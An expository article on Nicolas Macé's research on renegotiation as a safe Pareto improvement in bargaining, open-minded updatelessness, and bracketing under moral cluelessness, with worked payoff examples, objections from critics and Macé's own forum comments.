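In their method, renegotiation, each program contains a default program that bargains as the player would have without renegotiation. If both programs can renegotiate, they work out what their defaults would do against each other. If the result is wasteful, each program proposes a set of outcomes that are at least as good for both sides, and this set can depend on the other's program. If the two sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both sides. Otherwise, the default outcome stands.

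### The guaranteed minimum

Suppose Alice and Bob can reach three efficient deals, worth (7, 3), (5, 5) and (3, 7), with Alice's payoff first, and that conflict gives (0, 0). Each player gets 3 from their own worst efficient deal. The pair (3, 3) is called the Pareto meet minimum, and the theorem guarantees each player at least 3.

If Alice's default insists on (7, 3) and Bob's on (3, 7), they end in conflict. Suppose Alice adds a fallback that also accepts any outcome giving Bob exactly 3 and herself at least 3. This changes nothing if Bob was going to accept (7, 3) anyway, and otherwise she may get 3 instead of 0. Bob can reason in the same way and accept any outcome that gives Alice exactly 3 and himself at least 3. The two fallbacks overlap only at (3, 3), so each gets 3, although they never agreed on a fair division.

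Alice has a reason not to offer more. If her fallback included (5, 5), Bob could reject her favourite deal, (7, 3), and get 5 instead of 3. If the fallback gives him only 3, he gains nothing by rejecting that deal.

The theorem assumes each player is certain that programs which don't renegotiate will treat a renegotiating program exactly as they would treat its default, and that the other player won't respond to a fallback by accepting fewer outcomes. Players can otherwise be badly wrong about how the other side will bargain. The theorem also requires that players choose the more accommodating program when they expect to do equally well either way, and that the rule for picking an outcome leave no one worse off when the programs add outcomes that both sides like at least as much. Earlier work by Matthew Rabin guaranteed the same minimum only for players who know each other's strategies.

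The setting is also idealised, in that players know each other's payoffs, read each other's code perfectly and submit their programs at the same time. Macé's July 2024 exposition, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, adds a condition from decision theory that an agent must either believe its own choice is almost no evidence about what others will choose, or ignore such evidence.

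The value of the guarantee depends on the game. In the example above, if the four outcomes are the only ones available, Alice and Bob can reach (3, 3) only through a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of conflict. They can avoid conflict altogether only if they have a less harmful way to fall short of a good deal.

In the exposition, two countries divide a territory worth 100, and a war costs each of them 50. An efficient deal could leave either country with nothing, so the guaranteed minimum is 0. The countries could still waste the whole value of the territory, but neither would end up worse off than if it had surrendered. This limit on losses is the important part for a charity concerned with worst cases. If two powers would both rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the theorem implies that they will avoid annihilation.

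DiGiovanni and colleagues also proved that renegotiation can't guarantee more, even with many rounds that must each benefit both sides. If each player thinks the other will probably concede almost everything by the last round, each makes the smallest concessions allowed. In the example they could finish at (3.01, 3.01), although (5, 5) was available throughout. For any number of rounds and any margin, however small, some beliefs that satisfy the theorem's assumptions leave both players within that margin of the minimum.

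### Reasons to opt out

The assumption that nobody punishes a fallback was harder to defend than the three researchers had thought. They had argued that Bob gains nothing by accepting fewer outcomes when Alice adds a fallback. Lukas Finnveden, whom they had thanked for comments on the paper, pointed out a flaw in this argument, and one of the three acknowledged it in an update on LessWrong.

In the example, if there is no fallback, Bob gets 3 when his program concedes to Alice's demand for 7 and 0 when it refuses. With the fallback, he gets 3 either way. Conceding no longer gains him anything, and Alice may ask for less if she expects him to refuse. Alice's fallback therefore gives Bob a reason to write a tougher program, and she may get 3 where she would have got 7.

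The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but this makes one of them much less plausible. The update proposes that Alice offer the fallback only if Bob doesn't become tougher in response, which would remove his incentive to do so. Its author called this promising but wasn't very confident that it would work. The conference paper uses the original definition, without this condition.

CLR has since treated the problem as a general one. In a 2026 post listed on its *Research* page, CLR used renegotiation as the main example and discussed three reasons an agent might expect to do better by opting out of an SPI, and when each can be blocked. One is the incentive to make higher demands. This is essentially Bob's situation, since making failure less harmful also makes it less risky to ask for more.

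An agent might also opt out to signal that it is aggressive. If only timid agents accept a safety net, opponents will press harder against any agent that accepts one. In the 2025 paper, DiGiovanni and colleagues excluded this by assuming that others respond to a renegotiating program as they would to its default. They recognised that the assumption could fail when one side moves first, because its decision to renegotiate could reveal private information.

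The remaining reason is disagreement over which SPI to use. One country may accept only a lottery weighted by military strength, and the other only a fair coin. The fallbacks at (3, 3) were meant to solve part of this problem by giving both sides a minimum they could reach without coordinating. They never determined how to divide anything above that minimum, and they now work only if the assumption about punishment can be repaired.

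Commitment races add another difficulty. In the 2026 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni warned that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might lock in commitments that make an SPI impossible. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Neither can then use a renegotiation procedure that it left out of its commitment. The theorem avoids this case by assuming that every program can read the others before it acts.

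These difficulties don't refute the basic idea, and in the comments on the exposition one of the three described renegotiation only as a proof of concept. But they do mean that the 2025 paper is better evidence that rational agents could have selfish reasons to avoid the worst conflicts than that real AI systems will. DiGiovanni has since turned to the question about real AI systems. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test AI models for behaviour and reasoning that would get in the way of SPIs, and the Center on Long-Term Risk lists his plans to continue the SPI work in 2027.

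## Work with Clifton and Kollin on limited awareness and cluelessness

An agent that commits early may do so before it has thought of something that matters to the choice. Macé, Clifton and Kollin discussed this risk in their July 2023 post *Open-minded updatelessness*. Two years later, they and DiGiovanni wrote about the related ethical problem of how to choose between options when most of their consequences are unknown.

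### Updatelessness

An updateless agent acts on the plan that looked best from its prior beliefs, even after learning more. The standard example is a bet on a fair coin with someone who can predict the agent's choices. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses the agent $100. Before the toss, though, a plan to pay has an expected value of half of $1,000 minus half of $100, or $450, so an updateless agent pays.

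The same attitude makes an agent hard to bully in Chicken. In Macé and colleagues' version, a predictor that knows exactly how Alice will respond moves first, and Alice sees its move before making hers. She gets 0 if she insists and the predictor yields, −1 if she yields and the predictor insists, and −10 if both insist. An ordinary agent will yield once the predictor has insisted, since −1 is better than −10. The predictor foresees this and insists. But if Alice plans to insist whatever happens, the predictor foresees that too and yields.

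They then added a "crazy" predictor, which insists no matter what Alice plans to do. Alice's prior probability of facing this type is *p*.

| Alice's plan | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always insist** | 0 | −10 | −10*p* |
| **Yield if the predictor insists** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Always insisting is the better plan as long as *p* is below one tenth.

### A possibility that Alice had not thought of

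Suppose now that crazy predictors have never occurred to Alice. She plans to insist and is certain that the predictor will yield. When it insists too, she realises that it might be crazy. This is awareness growth, which means conceiving of a possibility for the first time rather than changing the probability of a known one.

Ordinary Bayesian updating can't deal with this, because it only moves probability among hypotheses the agent already has. Alice had given those a total probability of 1, which leaves nothing for a new one. She needs a new prior over the longer list of possibilities.

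A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the discovery and insists. An open-minded one works out what probability she should have given to the crazy predictor at the start, had she thought of it, and follows the plan that would have been best on that prior. If that probability is one half, always insisting would have been worth −5 on average, so Alice yields. If it is 5 per cent, insisting would have been worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so she still insists.

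In the 5 per cent case, Alice insists even though she can work out that she is about to crash. A normal predictor would have foreseen her plan and yielded, so one that insists must be crazy. An agent who updated on the predictor's move in the ordinary way would yield, whatever her prior had been. The open-minded agent adds the new hypothesis to her prior but doesn't treat the predictor's move as evidence for it.

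The result therefore depends heavily on the revised prior, and Macé and colleagues left open how to set it. They mentioned giving each hypothesis equal probability, but called this unrealistic. Alice might do better to consider what kinds of evolutionary process could have produced her opponent. A popular rule called reverse Bayesianism keeps the relative probabilities of the old hypotheses fixed, but it doesn't directly constrain the probability of the new one, which Alice needs.

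Open-mindedness can also make Alice exploitable. If her revised prior for the crazy type would be above one tenth, a normal predictor can insist just to make her think of that type. She then yields and gets −1, where a closed-minded agent would have got 0. If Alice instead kept her old plan whenever revising it would let someone exploit her, she would always insist in this game, and crash into every predictor that really is crazy. Macé and his co-authors showed that no rule can always be both unexploitable and optimal on the revised prior, and they preferred optimality.

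Crazy predictors may be rare. The more realistic worry is that an AI system commits to a bargaining position before it has thought of a notion of fairness that its counterpart has already committed to.

### Objections to the open-minded version

One commenter on the post thought the new theory was unnecessary. If Alice knows that her model is incomplete, she can give some probability to a catch-all hypothesis, "something I haven't thought of", and maximise expected value as usual. One of the three replied that she should do this, and that it might prevent some bad commitments, but that it doesn't settle what she should do once she has thought of the crazy predictor. She could still judge her plan either by the old prior, catch-all included, or by the one she now thinks she should have had. The reply seems right, since making Alice more cautious beforehand doesn't determine how she should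 respond to a particular discovery.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had first written about commitment races, raised a harder problem. If agents revise their priors when they meet unexpected behaviour, each has a reason to behave unexpectedly. An agent could commit to an outlandish threat so that others become aware of it, revise their priors and give in, and the race would start again. The reply was that an open-minded agent is no worse off than one that had known of such threats from the beginning, and that others can only make it aware of things it would have wanted to know. This is a good defence of Alice's choice, but it doesn't show that open-minded agents would stop racing.

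In February 2024 Martín Soto, whom the three had thanked for comments, argued more broadly that he doubted superintelligent systems would avoid bargaining failures simply by being updateless. Learning helps an agent choose well, but if its choice depends on what it learns about others, they can manipulate it. Two agents that both refuse to learn can still end up in a commitment race. Soto expected no simple rule for what an agent should let itself learn, and thought it unlikely that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness. He thought open-mindedness helps to identify partial commitments that are probably safe, but doesn't remove this trade-off. He acknowledged that this was disputed.

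Abram Demski, who had worked on the same trade-off with Soto, published *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory) that August. In a LessWrong topic-page definition last edited in May 2026, Demski writes that UDT works well in well-defined problems that the prior made likely, but in some senses does not learn. Open-minded UDT is meant to combine the advantages of updating and not updating by allowing some changes in probabilities. This is compatible with Soto's argument because it leaves open which changes to allow.

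Macé and his co-authors had said they might write a sequel about when an open-minded agent would choose to become closed-minded. The topic page lists only their original post and two by Demski.

### Cluelessness

An altruist who wants to do the most good faces a similar difficulty, because most consequences of any action lie in a future nobody can foresee in detail. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, dated 8 September 2025, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues proposed a way to choose despite this uncertainty. Macé is the paper's fourth author, with CLR listed as his affiliation.

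They adapted an example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. A donor can either pay for malaria nets, which will save a child (here called Amina), or buy a treat for a critically ill child (Leo). Saving lives may also increase the population, which could speed up economic growth or exhaust natural resources. The table gives the value of each donation to everyone affected, with future generations counted as one beneficiary.

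| | Amina | Leo | Future, if resources last | Future, if resources run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nets** | 10 | 0 | 50 | −100 |
| **Treat** | 0 | 1 | 50 | −100 |

The chance that resources run out is 30 per cent if the donor pays for the treat, which makes the treat worth 6 in total. If the donor buys nets, the evidence supports only a range for that chance, from 30 to 80 per cent.

This is an imprecise probability, which represents a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of one. On this approach, one option is better than another only if it does at least as well on every probability in the set and better on at least one. The nets are worth 15 if the chance of depletion is 30 per cent and −60 if it is 80 per cent. They beat the treat if the chance is below 36 per cent and lose to it if the chance is higher. The donor is therefore clueless, meaning they have no justified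 view on which option has the better total consequences, and standard consequentialism permits either.

Many people would still buy the nets. Kollin and colleagues tried to justify this with bracketing, which means setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest.

### Bottom-up and top-down bracketing

Bottom-up bracketing considers the beneficiaries one at a time. The donor knows that the nets are better for Amina and the treat is better for Leo, but not which is better for future generations. The donor therefore leaves future generations out and adds up the other effects, which favor the nets by 10 to 1.

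Top-down bracketing starts from the largest groups for which the donor can compare the two options' total value, meaning groups to which nobody can be added without making the donor clueless. If there are several such groups, one option ranks higher only if it is at least as good for all of them and better for at least one. Here the only such group is Amina and Leo, so the nets rank higher again.

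The two methods come apart in another of the paper's examples, in which the probability of a wet year could be anything from 0 to 1. (The names and the weather are added here.)

| | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | Ruth 1, Sam 10, Tara 0 | Ruth 1, Sam 0, Tara 10 |
| **Option B** | Ruth 0, Sam 0, Tara 20 | Ruth 0, Sam 20, Tara 0 |

Option B produces a total of 20 in either kind of year, and option A only 11. But the weather determines which option is better for Sam and which is better for Tara. Under bottom-up bracketing, both are therefore left out, and A is better because Ruth gains a single point from it. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option with a better total in every state of the world is better overall. Under top-down bracketing, B is better because its total for all three people is higher whatever the weather. Kollin and colleagues favoured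 top-down bracketing for this reason.

Top-down bracketing also gives an odd result. Suppose a fourth person, Uma, has the same payoffs as Ruth. The method selects A when applied only to Ruth and Sam, and also when applied only to Tara and Uma. But when applied to all four, it selects B, which is better by 20 to 12. The researchers accepted this because Sam and Tara provide a strong reason for B only when considered together.

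### Rankings that go in a circle

The main objection to both methods is that they can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, because each comparison may leave out different people. In the paper's example, the first of two beneficiaries gets 2 from A, 1 from B and 0 from C. Only this beneficiary counts when comparing A with B or B with C, because it is unclear which option is better for the second. But C is clearly better than A for the second beneficiary, by enough to outweigh the first one's loss, so C ranks above A.

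An agent with circular preferences seems open to exploitation. Suppose it has A and can swap it for A−, a slightly worse version. If it refuses, it can later swap A for B, and if it refuses that too, A for C. Reasoning backwards, the agent expects to choose C over A at the last step, so it expects to take B at the step before, because it prefers B to C. Since it also prefers A− to B, it accepts A− at the start, although it could have kept A by refusing every swap.

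Kollin and colleagues answered that the agent should compare whole plans and first discard any that standard consequentialism rules out. This eliminates both taking A− and keeping A to the end, because the agent could instead get C, which has a better total on every probability. The remaining plans lead to B and C, and bracketing favors B. This prevents the sure loss, but the agent ends up with B even though A was available throughout and bracketing ranks A above B. The researchers weren't confident that this was the best extension of their theory, especially where an agent could gather information that would change whom it leaves out.

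They also denied that a circle makes a single choice among A, B and C impossible, because one can use a rule that permits all three. If "better than" cannot by definition go in a circle, that matters little, because a bracketing ranking can instead describe which of two options one ought to choose.

### The case for near-term causes

People are generally more clueless about the distant future than about the next few years. Kollin and colleagues concluded that bracketing favours near-term causes over longtermism, which gives most weight to the distant effects of our actions. This seems to count against much of CLR's own work on s-risks too.

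Longtermists can reply that some events, such as human extinction, would fix the course of the future and are clearly good or bad. The four researchers answered that it may still be unclear whether a given action makes such an event more or less likely. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon. They also returned to the catch-all from the debate about Alice, which covers the possibilities one hasn't thought of. There is no principled way to decide how probable these are, so they held that one's probabilities for the far future should be very imprecise.

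This conclusion depends on the assumption that cluelessness is so widespread. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had argued that no plausible amount of imprecision would undermine longtermism, using work on AI risk as their example. Kollin and colleagues called this unjustified confidence. The two sides disagree about how wide a range of probabilities the evidence allows, and the theory of bracketing cannot settle that question.

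It is also unclear how often bracketing provides any guidance. In *Bracketing cluelessness*, Clifton (2025) acknowledged that the largest groups may conflict, and that it is hard to say what the beneficiaries should be. If they are people, the donor's choice affects who will exist, because it slightly changes when people are conceived. One large group would then consist of happy people who exist only if the donor buys the nets, and another of those who exist only if the donor doesn't. These groups favour different choices, so top-down bracketing provides no recommendation. Treating regions of space and time as the beneficiaries may avoid the conflict, but regions don't seem to matter morally.

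### Criticism in 2026

In August 2026, a critic using the pseudonym Impartial Partially defended the method that the paper had rejected. The critic argued in *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026) that altruists owe concern to individuals, so they should first ask what each person has reason to want. In the weather example, Ruth would object to option B. Given what the chooser believes, neither Sam nor Tara could object to A. The critic would therefore choose A and give up statewise dominance.

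The argument is attractive to someone who thinks morality is about what each person could complain about, but less so to someone who wants to do the most good, because choosing A gives up 9 units of welfare for certain. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) reported in *Results* that the essay shared second place in a competition with 76 entries. Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni judged the competition. *Results* says they saw some promise in the winning essays but had not significantly changed their minds.

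Clifton called the case for bottom-up bracketing compelling, but wanted the critic to address people who exist only if one makes a particular choice. If these people count, there may be so many on each side that the method gives no answer. DiGiovanni agreed, and added that a lack of answers would show only that bracketing didn't provide the guidance the critic had promised, not that it was false.

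Another reader described an action that would give the agent a snack, leave broken glass that would probably injure someone in a century, and affect the far future in some unknown way. If the unknown effects make it unclear whether the injured person is worse off overall, bracketing recommends the action. The reader found this perverse, since the injury is one of the few foreseeable consequences. The recommendation depends on whether one counts whole lives or shorter episodes, because the injury outweighs the snack if it counts separately.

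### Macé's own comments

Macé co-wrote all his papers and long posts on these subjects, so the best evidence of his individual views is a handful of comments on the Effective Altruism Forum by an account named "Nicolas Mace". The profile lists no biography or employer, but the account is very probably his, because the name matches except for the accent, several comments are about bracketing and cluelessness, and in one the commenter thanks "Anthony" for a post on the subject.

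In one discussion, Macé considered the case of a sniper named Emily. Firing will hurt her shoulder. The bullet may hit a terrorist, which would be good overall, or a child, which would be terrible, and the chances are unknown. Looking only at the terrorist favours firing, while looking only at the child or only at Emily's shoulder favours not firing.

Macé leaned towards deciding by the pain in Emily's shoulder, though he was "pretty unsure what to make of this". Firing hurts her shoulder wherever the bullet goes, whereas the terrorist is a reason to fire only if the bullet would hit him, and the child is a reason to hold fire only if it would hit the child. He also saw a possible reason not to consider the terrorist alone, since that would leave out Emily and the child together. Firing is never better for those two, so one is not clueless about whether it benefits them. When another user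 suggested making the pain uncertain too, Macé agreed that the shoulder would lose its special status, and he no longer felt that bracketing favoured holding fire.

His tentative answer goes beyond the 2025 paper. Suppose that Emily, the child and the terrorist's potential victims count as separate beneficiaries, and that the chance of hitting either target could be as low as zero. Under top-down bracketing, holding fire is then better for one group, Emily and the child, and firing is better for another, the potential victims, so there is no verdict. Under bottom-up bracketing, all three remain in the comparison and the totals can't be compared.

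In reply to Anthony's post, Macé asked what makes an effect "speculative" and offered two guesses. An effect might be speculative if it depends heavily on unsettled ideas in physics or metaphysics, such as a theory of consciousness or cosmology, or if it depends heavily on facts or mechanisms that nobody has thought of yet, such as new ways of training AI or unknown routes to extinction. The second guess applies to altruism the 2023 post's concern that an agent may be missing a crucial possibility.

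He also doubted that people could avoid cluelessness by hedging, which means combining several projects so that each makes up for the possible harms of the others. Suppose that, at worst, one project gives farmed animals 4 units of welfare and takes 3 from wild animals, while another takes 2 from farmed animals and gives wild animals 4. Splitting the money equally leaves farmed animals at least 1 unit better off and wild animals at least 0.5. But each project's total is already positive without the other, at 1 and 2.

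Macé sketched a proof that this holds in general. If a portfolio leaves every group at least as well off as doing nothing would, at least one of its projects must be at least as good overall as doing nothing. A donor who is clueless about every project therefore cannot build such a portfolio. The proof assumes that gains and losses can be added up across groups. If there is no common scale for the welfare of farmed and wild animals, the proof doesn't apply, and hedging might still help.
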